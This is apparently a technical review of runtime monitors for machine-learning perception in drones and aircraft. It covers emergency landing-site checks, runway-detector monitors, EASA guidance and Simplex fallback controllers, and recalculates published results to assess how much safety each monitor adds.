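| Images | Reduction from the network | Recall | False-alarm rate | Further reduction from the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
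| Unaltered | 0.502 | 0.816 | 0.105 | 0.144 |
| Brightness | 0.396 | 0.863 | 0.165 | 0.144 |
| Fog | 0.327 | 0.657 | 0.200 | 0.099 |
| Motion blur | 0.321 | 0.941 | 0.505 | 0.026 |
| Shifted pixels | 0.500 | 0.695 | 0.141 | 0.134 |
| Pixel trap | 0.519 | 0.858 | 0.170 | 0.087 |

The monitor had its highest recall on images with motion blur, where it also gave the smallest benefit. It rejected 94 per cent of the unsafe sites in those images, but also half of the safe ones, so recall alone would have been misleading. In fog it missed a third of the unsafe sites, probably because a sharper view does not remove the fog.

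The published rates also show how unreliable the sites are. On unaltered images, re-examination had a precision of 0.813. Together with its recall and false-alarm rate, this implies that about 36 per cent of the sites the network proposed contained a forbidden pixel. Of the sites the monitor accepted, about 10 per cent still contained one, rising to 32 per cent in fog. These figures may overstate the danger, because the drone flies to the best-ranked accepted site, which may be safer than the average one, and a forbidden pixel may lie at the very edge of the zone. Even so, they are much too high for a system meant to keep drones off roads. Guerin and colleagues conclude that existing monitors are not robust enough to ensure the safety of critical systems.

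Averaged over the six conditions, re-examination reduced hazard by 0.106. This is close to the Safety Gain of 0.108 in the later rescoring.

Re-examination worked better than the two methods based on uncertainty, which suggests that getting better information about a site helps more than analyzing the network's uncertainty more closely. Processing the whole image at full resolution would take a minute, but processing a few small patches takes two seconds. The first network pass only has to find sites to re-examine.

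### Wind and the default landing spot

The 3.4-metre safety radius does not account for wind. The drone is supposed to fly to the site and open its parachute there. If it did so at a height of 50 metres, descending at 5 metres per second in a wind of 3 metres per second, it would drift 30 metres. To stay within 3.4 metres, it would have to open the parachute less than 6 metres above the ground, which may not leave enough time for the parachute to open. At 5 centimetres per pixel, a 30-metre radius is 600 pixels, more than the height of the reduced image. Many of the test sites would probably fail a check with that radius, so the results measure how well the monitor recognises forbidden ground but provide little evidence of where the drone would land.

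The parachute comparison has its own weakness. The tilted camera does not show the ground directly below the drone, so Guerin and colleagues used the bottom centre of the image instead. The total hazard reduction on unaltered images was 0.646, so this spot had an average hazard of at least 0.646. A drone that usually flies over parks would start from a lower hazard and gain less.

The number of images is also small. UAVid's 270 training and validation images come from 27 videos. If every video supplied the same number of images, the 70 validation images show only seven places. All were taken from a similar height and camera angle, so they do not test the system at the delivery drone's height of 120 metres. The alterations to the images were synthetic, and the tests involved no drone flights.

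### People and cars that move

The 2022 system decides from a single image, so a car that arrives a second later does not count. de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments*, give the drone a memory. Their network labels each new image, and the system converts the labels into risk values from 0 for grass to 4 for people and vehicles. It then updates a map of the ground by keeping the highest risk ever seen at each point:

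$$\mathcal R_k^{\text{global}}=\max\big(\mathcal R_{k-1}^{\text{global}},\ \mathcal R_k\big)$$

The system remembers earlier risk ratings, so a patch of road where a car has passed stays rated high-risk after the car has gone. This memory also helps when the network stops detecting a pedestrian for a few images. The drone descends only while the chosen landing point stays near the centre of its view, and otherwise pauses.

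A map that never removes detections also keeps every false one, so the safe area would shrink the longer the drone scans the ground. If the network wrongly detects a person at a given point in one image out of 1,000, independently each time, that point has a 14 per cent chance of being marked unsafe after 15 seconds at ten images a second.

De la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues tested the system with *ViVa-SAFELAND* (2025), a program that lets an emulated drone fly over recorded video of real streets. They ran 100 trials in each of four scenes with moving traffic and people. The system landed successfully in 90 to 100 per cent of trials, compared with 45 to 66 per cent for a drone that landed at a random point. Random landing is an easy baseline to beat, and the 400 trials covered only four scenes.

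A landing counted as successful if no high-risk pixel lay within half a metre. In the main test, the same segmentation network judged this from a virtual camera at 30 metres, so the test would miss any error the network made in both views. The researchers therefore labelled one video by hand. Both methods gave a success rate of 98 per cent, which is good support for the network's judgements on that video.

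The greater problem is that the system treats an empty road as a valid landing site, and one of the paper's illustrations shows it choosing one. Memory does not make this safe, because a road in use can stay empty while the system watches it. If cars pass at random, one a minute on average, there is a 78 per cent chance that none appears in 15 seconds. The 90 per cent success rate can therefore include landings that belong in the worst category of the 2021 hazard analysis.

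*Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) treats roads similarly, marking a road as a potential landing zone and withdrawing it when a vehicle appears. On suburban video from a DJI Mavic drone, the system chose open grassy medians in 94 per cent of images. A median is usually the strip between two carriageways, so a drone under a parachute could easily drift from it into traffic.

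People look small in images taken from a drone, which makes them hard to detect. Loera Ponce and colleagues found that their network assigned the right risk level to fewer than 80 per cent of the pixels that show people, and that it sometimes missed people entirely in views from higher up. They suggest enlarging every high-risk area. This helps when the network detects part of a person, but if it detects no part of them, there is no area to enlarge.

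Several images can also be used to accumulate evidence. *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) updates the probability that a site is safe with each new image, using signs of flatness, slope and obstacles, and rejects any site smaller than the drone needs. One false detection therefore does not permanently rule out a site. But the method can become overconfident if successive images share an error. If each image doubles the odds that a site is safe, treating ten images as independent multiplies the odds by 1,024, even if all ten repeat one mistake that should count only once. These signs alone also do not exclude roads, which are flat and often clear.

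### Written rules on top of segmentation

*Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning for Interpretable Safe UAV Landing* (Qian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuroSymLand, a system that keeps the safety rules separate from the network. It turns the segmentation into a graph of objects and their relations, then applies the rules to that graph. A language model drafted the rules before the flight and experts corrected them, so no language model runs on the drone. A landing site must also pass in every image over a short window, which is an "always" property.

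The comparison covered 72 simulated scenes. Some methods made no choice in some of them, and the number of unsafe choices can be calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Safe choice | Unsafe choice | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSymLand | 61 | 11 | 0 |
| Same graph with simpler hand-written rules | 58 | 13 | 1 |
| PEACE, which segments from text prompts | 57 | 15 | 0 |
| Segmentation with optical flow (motion between images) | 53 | 10 | 9 |
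| SafeUAV, a small segmentation network | 47 | 25 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision, a small vision-language model | 37 | 35 | 0 |

Qian and colleagues rank the methods by safe choices, which puts their own first. The optical-flow method made one fewer unsafe choice because it declined nine difficult scenes. Which method is better depends on what the drone does when it has no landing site. Over a busy road, opening the parachute may be worse than landing at a doubtful site, but over a park it may be fine.

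All 11 of NeuroSymLand's failures involved segmentation errors. In one scene, the network labelled pipes as a surface fit for landing. A rule about pipes cannot help if the graph contains no pipes, so better rules cannot replace a check on the labels.

### Language models as site inspectors

Vision-language models can also check landing sites for dangers that have no label in UAVid, such as a school playground at break time. In *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used five of these models as monitors. A segmentation network proposed sites in aerial images of Potsdam and satellite images of Nanjing, and each model accepted or rejected each one. People had judged 57 per cent of the Potsdam sites and 63 per cent of the Nanjing sites suitable.

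The paper reports precision and recall for accepting good sites. Converted into the terms used for the other monitors, the results are:

| Model | Potsdam: unsuitable sites rejected | Potsdam: suitable sites rejected | Nanjing: unsuitable sites rejected | Nanjing: suitable sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 49% | 78% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 35% | 86% | 38% |
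| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 79% | 23% | 81% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 42% | 89% | 25% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70% | 30% | 73% | 17% |

Claude missed only one of the unsuitable Potsdam sites but more than a fifth of those in Nanjing, while GPT-5.4 did much better in Nanjing than in Potsdam. A team therefore cannot assume that a model that tests well in one city will work as well in another. The models also rejected 17 to 49 per cent of the suitable sites, compared with about 10 per cent for full-resolution re-examination on UAVid, though this comparison is rough because the images and the definition of a good site differ.

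In a second test, the model Doubao received four sites, a list of nearby places from a map for each, and facts such as the time of day. It judged the best site suitable and the worst unsuitable in 68 per cent of the Potsdam cases and 67 per cent of the Nanjing cases. Without the map information, the figures fell to 40 and 44 per cent.

Hua and colleagues acknowledge that cloud models may respond too slowly in an emergency, and suggest preparing a risk map of the region in advance. That would remove most of the delay, but a drone that has lost its position could not use the map, and stored satellite images cannot show where crowds are now.

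A smaller model can run on the drone. In *LLM-Land* (Cai, Wu and Zhou, 2025), one network describes the camera image in a sentence. A small language model uses that sentence and relevant entries from a store of safety rules (retrieval-augmented generation) to decide whether there is a moving obstacle and how much room to leave around it. A conventional planner still steers the drone.

In simulated landings near a walking figure, a drone using a language model with stored rules reached its target without coming within a metre of the figure in 96 per cent of 50 trials. The success rate was 34 per cent with the planner alone and 6 per cent with a language model but no stored rules. Unreliable advice from the model was therefore worse than no advice, just as an overcautious monitor can be worse than no monitor. Larger models did not consistently do better. Cai and colleagues attribute one 3-billion-parameter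 model's 60 per cent success rate to its slower response, but another model of that size did better than a faster one half its size, so speed is only part of the explanation.

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, moved the system onto a small onboard computer. A query takes about 0.8 seconds, and the system sends only one query for each category of object and stores the answer. The landing results are almost identical to the 2025 results, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

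The 2026 paper adds a simulated flight among two walkers and two cars. Over 20 runs, collisions fell from 1.35 to 0.45 per run, while the average path grew from 54.5 to 68.7 metres. But the system already had stored answers for people, cars and trucks, and never queried the language model during these runs. A fixed table with three clearances might have done just as well, a comparison Cai and colleagues leave to future work.

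The system also keeps a record of a person who disappears behind an object, but only for 3 seconds and only at the last position seen. One of the simulated pedestrians walks at 1.2 metres per second and could be 3.6 metres from that position when the record expires. This approach works better for short gaps in detection than for a pedestrian who walks behind a van and comes out on the other side.

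### Flight tests

Real flights are much rarer than simulations in this work. The 2025 team flew a small drone indoors towards a landing point, with a stationary, life-sized manikin on a chair beside its path. The system recognised the manikin as an obstacle, and the drone rose over it and landed. A motion-capture system tracked the drone, and the language model ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but it gives no failure rate. According to its summary, the 2026 evidence-based system also flew only in a laboratory, with further tests in simulation.

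Practising emergency landings over a crowded street would endanger people, but researchers can test the parts separately. With permission, a drone can fly over a real street, choose and check its landing sites, and then return to base while people inspect its choices. Researchers can test the parachute descent on closed ground in measured wind. However, 30 independent trials without a failure would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

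## What do several monitors together achieve in runway detection?

In an experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, three monitors in series caught about half of a runway detector's errors but also rejected 39 per cent of the images the detector had got right. Runway detection suits combining monitors because engineers know a lot about the scene. Airport charts give the position and size of every runway, and an aircraft measures its own position and attitude (roll, pitch and yaw).

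### A detector with three monitors

A camera-based landing system finds the runway in an image and calculates the aircraft's position from it. Dario and colleagues tested only the first step, using YOLOv5-n, a small, fast network that draws a box around the runway. They used only the synthetic images, made with Google Earth Studio, from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset that also includes some real footage.

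Their operational design domain (ODD) requires a runway with distinctive markings, a view of the whole runway, clear daytime weather, and an aircraft inside the "landing cone" of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway and up to 4 degrees to either side, with a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. It also limits the aircraft's attitude, for example to 10 degrees of roll either way. Only 64 per cent of LARD's 12,212 training images met the cone's limits, and the team removed the rest before training.

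Each test image then passes through three checks:

1. The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. It cannot check the weather, because LARD does not record it.
2. The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training images.
3. The detector runs, and the out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor compares the activations behind each detection with boxes built from correct detections.

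The ODD monitor's task was easy here because LARD stores the exact position for every image. A real aircraft would need satellite navigation and inertial sensors to determine its position. If the camera is a backup for satellite navigation, the ODD monitor loses its input when the aircraft needs the camera.

### Half the errors, but nearly the same error rate

The test set contains 2,212 images of 79 runways that the detector had never processed. An image counts as wrong if the detector misses the runway or draws a box that matches no runway with an intersection-over-union of at least 0.7, which is fairly strict. The detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of images. (The paper also reports that it found 78.1 per cent of the runways. With one runway per image, that would make at least 21.9 per cent of images wrong, so the two figures presumably come from slightly different settings.)

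The first three columns below show the published Safety Gain (SG), Residual Hazard (RH) and Availability Cost (AC). The last two are calculated from those values.

| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
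| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, RH falls by almost half. But RH also falls when a monitor simply lets fewer images through. The error rate among the images that the aircraft would actually use is

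$$\frac{RH}{1-SG-AC}=\frac{0.105}{1-0.097-0.311}\approx 17.7\%$$

which is only 2.5 percentage points better than with no monitor. The OMS monitor alone gets to 18.1 per cent with about a quarter of the rejections.

Discarding 40.8 per cent of the images at random would give an SG of about 0.082, compared with 0.097 for the three monitors together. The difference is about 32 images out of 2,212. On this test, the ODD and OOD monitors are each barely better than chance, while the OMS monitor catches almost twice as many errors as random rejection would.

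Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor are complementary, because the combined SG comes close to the sum of the individual ones (0.097 against 0.127). This is weaker evidence than it looks. Separately, the monitors catch 23, 20 and 20 per cent of the errors. Three unrelated monitors with those rates would together catch

$$1-0.77\times0.80\times0.80\approx 51\%$$

and the real ones catch 48. Three monitors that rejected images at random would also add up in this way. The figures do show that the monitors are not all catching the same errors, which is worth knowing, but not that each one covers a weakness of the others.

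### Rejecting images outside the operating conditions

Dario and colleagues offer a good reply to part of this criticism. They argue that nobody should feed the detector images from outside its ODD, even if it happens to get some of them right, because the designers have no basis for relying on it there. On this view, most of the ODD monitor's AC should not count against it, because the aircraft never had permission to use those images.

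In this test the detector was wrong on 22 per cent of images outside the cone and just under 20 per cent of those inside, so the boundary made little difference to its error rate. The ODD monitor's AC also depends heavily on the dataset. A fifth of the test images lie outside the cone, where an aircraft on a normal approach should rarely be.

The reply doesn't justify the OOD monitor, though. Among images inside the cone, where the designers intended the system to work, adding the OMS monitor lowers the error rate from 19.6 to 17.6 per cent and rejects about 7 per cent of the correct answers. Adding the OOD monitor as well leaves the error rate nearly unchanged at 17.7 per cent but raises the share of correct answers rejected to about 24 per cent.

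The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has flown monitors of both kinds. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used a drone to stand in for an air taxi. Its network checks the landing pad for people, and the aircraft must abort the landing if the network detects any. For the flight tests, the team put puppets on the ground.

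They distinguish the conditions for the aircraft from the narrower conditions for the network:

| | Aircraft | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

The height limits exist because people occupy fewer pixels in images taken from higher up, and the speed limit exists because fast flight blurs the image. Torens and colleagues set the ranges from the available training data and their own judgement. They report that the flight tests indicate a benefit for performance and safety.

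Every landing includes a final 20 metres in which the network is outside its ODD. At a descent rate of 2 metres per second, this takes ten seconds, long enough for someone to walk onto the pad. An ODD monitor can report that the network's output should no longer be relied on, but something else has to detect people during that time.

### Damaged images

A second experiment gives better evidence that the OOD monitor is useful. Dario and colleagues altered the test images in five ways, at three levels each. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the changes, and they tested only the other two monitors. Here are five of the fifteen cases, with percentages calculated from the published values.

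| Alteration | Wrong without a monitor | Rejected by OOD monitor | Wrong among those it accepts | Rejected by OMS monitor | Wrong among those it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, low | 28.1% | 81.0% | 22.6% | 15.1% | 25.3% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 78.6% | 29.0% | 14.3% | 23.8% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 40.6% | 17.0% | 39.3% |
| Noise, low | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0% | 15.3% | 33.1% |
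| Noise, medium | 60.0% | 100% | None accepted | 18.3% | 68.9% |

At the lowest noise level, the OOD monitor removes every error by rejecting 99.8 per cent of the 2,212 images, which leaves about four. The detector had been right on two thirds of the rejected images. Rejecting nearly every image may still be the right response to a broken sensor.

Frosted blur shows the opposite problem. At medium strength it nearly doubles the detector's error rate, but the OOD monitor rejects about as many images as it does without blur, evidently because the four image statistics don't change much. The detector's error rate is slightly higher on the images the monitor accepts than on all images, so here the monitor is no better than chance.

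The OMS monitor performs surprisingly badly on noise. At the medium noise level, it rejects more right answers than wrong ones, and the error rate among accepted images rises from 60 to 69 per cent. This is probably because it examines the activations behind each detected box, so if noise makes the detector miss the runway altogether, there is no box to reject. Rules that begin "for every object" also fail to catch objects the detector has missed.

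Fog is a special case because the written ODD excludes it, but the ODD monitor had no weather data to check for it. The OOD monitor partly fills this gap by rejecting foggy images, though it rejects only 40 per cent of images in light fog. An ODD monitor could check for fog more reliably with a visibility sensor or the airport's weather report.

### How far this is from an aviation requirement

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an example of the standard a runway detector might have to meet. In the example, the safety analysis allows the detector to fail once in 10,000 approaches. To demonstrate that with 95 per cent confidence, a team would need about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure.

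An error rate of 17.7 per cent per image isn't directly comparable, since an approach produces many images. Durand and colleagues also train on every runway the aircraft is expected to use, while the LARD test used only new runways. Their detector is a small part of the landing system. A conventional program tracks the runway corners from image to image, and a health monitor checks that the confidence is high enough, the runway is the expected one, its corners fit together, and the calculated position hasn't jumped.

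Even so, the system is wrong on one in six of the images it accepts, which leaves many errors for the other parts to correct. Dario and colleagues say that availability with their monitors is too low for safety-critical use.

Durand and colleagues show that an ODD can also restrict a detector to conditions where it fails less often. They stopped estimating their detector's failure rate early, at 0.58 per cent, to illustrate what a team could do when the result misses the target. One remedy is to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where its failure rate is lower. An ODD monitor would then enforce a limit based on the detector's measured performance. The limits in the LARD experiment were based on the geometry of a normal approach, which may be why they separated right answers from wrong ones so poorly.

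### Do the runway corners fit together?

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) adapted a precise version of the health monitor's geometric check from satellite navigation, where engineers call it receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and clock error. With a fifth, it can check whether the measurements agree.

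The landing system does the same with the four corners of the runway:

1. A program cuts out a piece of the image, 224 by 224 pixels, that contains the runway.
2. The network predicts where each corner is. It also predicts a standard deviation for the horizontal and vertical error, so a blurred corner should get a larger one.
3. An optimiser finds the position and attitude from which the real runway's corners would best match the predictions. It gives uncertain corners less weight.
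4. The program calculates where the corners would appear from there, and how far each prediction is from that point.
5. It divides these differences by the predicted standard deviations, squares them and adds them up:

$$q=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(\frac{\Delta x_k^2}{\sigma_{x,k}^2}+\frac{\Delta y_k^2}{\sigma_{y,k}^2}\right)$$

6. If $q$ is above a threshold, the monitor rejects the whole set of corners.

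The check is possible because the four corners give eight measurements, two more than the six unknowns of position and attitude. If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, $q$ has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds a threshold $c$ is $e^{-c/2}$. For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is $-2\ln 0.01\approx 9.2$. More than a third of good images exceed a value of 2, but only about one in 8,000 exceeds 18.

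Implementations should follow the paper's text rather than its printed algorithm. The algorithm rejects an image when the probability density at $q$ is high, which would discard good fits and keep bad ones.

The networks placed the corners with an average error of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels and processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop. Their predicted standard deviations were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest enlarging them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. Without this correction, if real errors were 1.2 times as large as predicted, $q$ would grow by a factor of 1.44, and a threshold meant to reject 1 per cent of good images would reject about 4 per cent.

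To test the monitor, the team imitated a mistake they had seen the network make, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. In their plot, the values of $q$ for these faults are clearly separate from the normal ones. They don't give a detection rate, and they tried only this one large error. The accuracy figures may also be optimistic, because the team split LARD at random into training and validation images, and pictures of the same runway are very alike. Dario and colleagues had split their images by runway for that reason.

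Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check works worse the more the corner errors resemble each other, and that it cannot detect a fault at all if they are perfectly correlated. Suppose the network places all four corners 5 pixels too far left. The corners would appear in almost the same positions if the aircraft were pointing in a slightly different direction, so the optimiser finds a good fit and $q$ stays low. $q$ also stays low if the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size, because the corners fit together perfectly even though the aircraft is lined up with the wrong runway.

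Inertial sensors would help with the first of these by supplying the attitude, which leaves only three unknowns and five spare measurements instead of two. The parallel runway case requires a separate check of the aircraft's position against another source.

Conformal prediction can also give a margin of error, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Dario and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zouzou and colleagues that applies it to runway detection. For a bounding box, the score to calibrate is usually the number of pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole object. If calibration at 95 per cent gives a margin of 6 pixels, enlarging every new box by 6 pixels on each side will cover the object 95 per cent of the time, as long as the new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

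This guarantee is useful, but a distant runway may be only 10 pixels wide, and the enlarged box would then be 22 pixels wide. That box shows where to look but is probably too imprecise for calculating a position. There is also no box to enlarge when the detector misses the runway.

### Monitoring the features inside the network

In a later paper from the same Stanford laboratory, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) look for problems before the network outputs the runway corners. They try to establish which internal features the network relies on, then check that enough of them are present in each new image.

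Their network divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. These numbers rarely have a clear meaning individually, so the team used an algorithm that finds 512 recurring patterns, or "atoms", and approximates each patch as a sum of at most eight of them.

They then sorted the atoms using LARDv2, the second version of the dataset, whose images come from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite maps. A runway edge should appear in images from all four sources, while a colour tint may be typical of just one. If an atom is active in 10, 11, 9 and 10 per cent of the patches from the four sources, the standard deviation of these rates is only 7 per cent of their average, compared with 116 per cent for an atom with rates of 30, 4, 4 and 2 per cent. They labelled the half of the atoms with the steadier rates "content" and the other half "style".

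The network put about 82 per cent of its weight on content atoms. A second network, trained from scratch, put 80 per cent on them but made much larger errors, averaging 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4. The authors acknowledge that this score does not explain the difference in error.

For the runtime monitor, they fitted a simple formula that scores each image. The score starts low, each active atom can only raise it, and the monitor rejects the image if the total stays too low. In one setting the formula used 34 of the 512 atoms, 78 per cent of them content atoms. It reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one 96 per cent of the time.

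The definition of a bad image is the weak point. Good images were crops that contain the runway, and bad images were crops from the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the monitor learned to detect whether a runway is present. Valentin and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope detection. They did not test whether it separates right from wrong predictions when the runway is in view, which is what Dario and colleagues measured.

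Those errors matter most for landing because, according to the 2026 paper, a corner error of more than 2 pixels can put the calculated position out by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, so nearly half of the test images had errors of 2 pixels or more, although all of them contained a runway.

Unlike a distance or a confidence score, an alarm from this method comes with a list of what was missing, because an engineer can look at the patches that activate an atom and see threshold markings or the edge of the tarmac. However, the quality of the labels depends on the dataset. If all four sources show clear skies, the method will label an atom that responds to clear sky as content.

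### What EASA asks for

EASA's current guidance on machine learning is a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 covers systems that assist a person, and Level 2 covers systems that work with a person as a team. The paper leaves Level 3, advanced automation, for later guidance, so it probably does not cover a landing with no pilot involved. It is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in certification projects.

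It sets out what a developer should design the system to do:

| Subject | Objective | Example from runway detection |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Monitor that inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution | The landing cone and the image statistics |
| Output | Monitor that outputs stay within the specified performance limits | The geometric check of the corners |
| Confidence | Indicate the confidence in each output, and monitor that it stays at the specified level | The predicted standard deviations |
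| Records | Record the results of this monitoring | A log of every rejection and its cause |

The landing cone does not cover everything that "range and distribution" requires. Suppose a detector works best close to the runway and a tenth of its test images were taken near the 3-mile limit. If half the images from an airline's approaches are taken there, every image is still within range, but the average error rate from the tests no longer applies. A monitor can't detect this shift from one image. EASA also wants developers to use recorded data to look for such drift over time.

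EASA's objectives on monitoring do not mention the inside of the network. Valentin and colleagues (2026) argue that EASA also requires monitoring there, citing objectives about a system's "situation representation". Those objectives belong to the guidance on human factors, so it is less clear that they call for a monitor on activations. A developer who wants to rely on this reading should confirm it with EASA first.

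None of the monitoring objectives specifies how many errors a monitor must catch or how many good outputs it may reject. All three monitors in the LARD experiment could therefore help meet the objectives, even though together they barely lower the error rate. The limits on missed errors and rejected good outputs have to come from the safety assessment of the particular aircraft.

EASA is preparing more formal rules, and on 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA drafted it in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the consultation was to last three months, and a second proposal in 2026 was to apply the general framework to individual fields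 of aviation.

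## What should the vehicle do after an alarm, and what can be guaranteed?

EASA asks developers to monitor a learned component, but an alarm improves safety only if the vehicle responds to it. The usual design, called the Simplex architecture, keeps a simpler, thoroughly checked controller as a fallback and switches to it while that controller can still bring the vehicle to safety. This design supports a guarantee about how the vehicle will move, as long as the monitor gets correct information about the surroundings in time.

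### Using a controller nobody can verify

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Lui Sha, one of the architecture's inventors, explains the principle with a sorting program. Engineers may be able to prove a slow sorting program correct but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified program restricts it to rearranging the items, checks that the result is in order, and sets a time limit. If the fast program fails, the slow one sorts the items instead.

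A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore rejects a command only if it might take the vehicle to a state from which the simple controller could not recover. It lets all other commands through, even poor ones.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the limits where the secondary controller could fly it.

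### The switching condition

A vehicle that has not yet broken any rule may already be unable to avoid breaking one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, traveling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is still allowed, but no controller can stop it in time.

The monitor therefore needs a smaller set of states than the allowed ones. Let $\mathcal R$ be the recoverable states, meaning allowed states from which the fallback can keep the vehicle in $\mathcal R$ from then on. If $x$ is the current state and the fallback needs $\tau$ seconds to take effect, the learned controller may stay in charge only if

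$$\text{Reach}_{\tau}(x)\subseteq\mathcal R$$

where $\text{Reach}_{\tau}(x)$ contains every state the vehicle could get into during those $\tau$ seconds. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common shortcut: *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) shrinks the recoverable set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and on the length of a time step. The monitor then only has to check whether the current state is inside the smaller set.

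Computers are now fast enough to calculate reachable states during a drive. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the system switches to a safety controller if the area the car could reach overlaps an obstacle or the area another vehicle could reach.

The method does not depend on how the main controller works, so the controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed data on the aircraft's motion and the height of the terrain, but not on why the pilot had stopped flying.

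### How late can the alarm be?

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the switching condition is a short formula. If the car travels at speed $v$, brakes at $a$ and has a total delay of $\tau$, the distance $d$ to the obstacle must satisfy

$$d\ \ge\ v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), with braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs $15^2/12=18.75$ metres to stop. If the monitor needs five images to raise an alarm, at ten images a second, the 0.5-second delay adds 7.5 metres. The monitor must therefore start collecting those images at least 26.25 metres from the obstacle.

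If the fault appears at 20 metres instead, the car travels 7.5 metres before it brakes and has 12.5 left. It hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{15^2-2\times6\times12.5}\approx8.7$ metres per second, or 31 kilometres per hour.

The formula assumes the car keeps a constant speed during the delay, but a faulty controller might accelerate. If it accelerated at 3 metres per second squared, the car would reach 16.5 metres per second by the time the fallback took over, and would need 30.6 metres in total to stop. Either the monitor has to allow for the worst command the learned controller can give, or the engineers have to limit the controller's commands.

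The road surface can matter more than the delay. The distances below are for the same car, travelling at a constant 15 metres per second until it brakes, and assume that braking is half as strong on a wet road.

| | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 6 m/s² | 18.75 m | 26.25 m | 33.75 m |
| Wet road, 3 m/s² | 37.5 m | 45 m | 52.5 m |

If a team removed the monitor's delay entirely but kept the dry-road value in the rain, the car would switch at 18.75 metres, half the distance it needs.

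Recovery can also have a deadline. If a car has drifted into the path of an oncoming lorry, a backup controller that is certain to steer it back into its lane eventually may still act too late. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) points out that existing methods for designing backup controllers do not consider such deadlines.

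### A drone has no brakes to hold

A stationary car can usually wait for help, although stopping on a motorway creates a new danger. A drone in the air has no equivalent option because hovering drains its battery. It needs a safe place to land, and it can reach an unrecoverable state while it checks the ground for one. If it descends by parachute instead, it can still cause a road accident.

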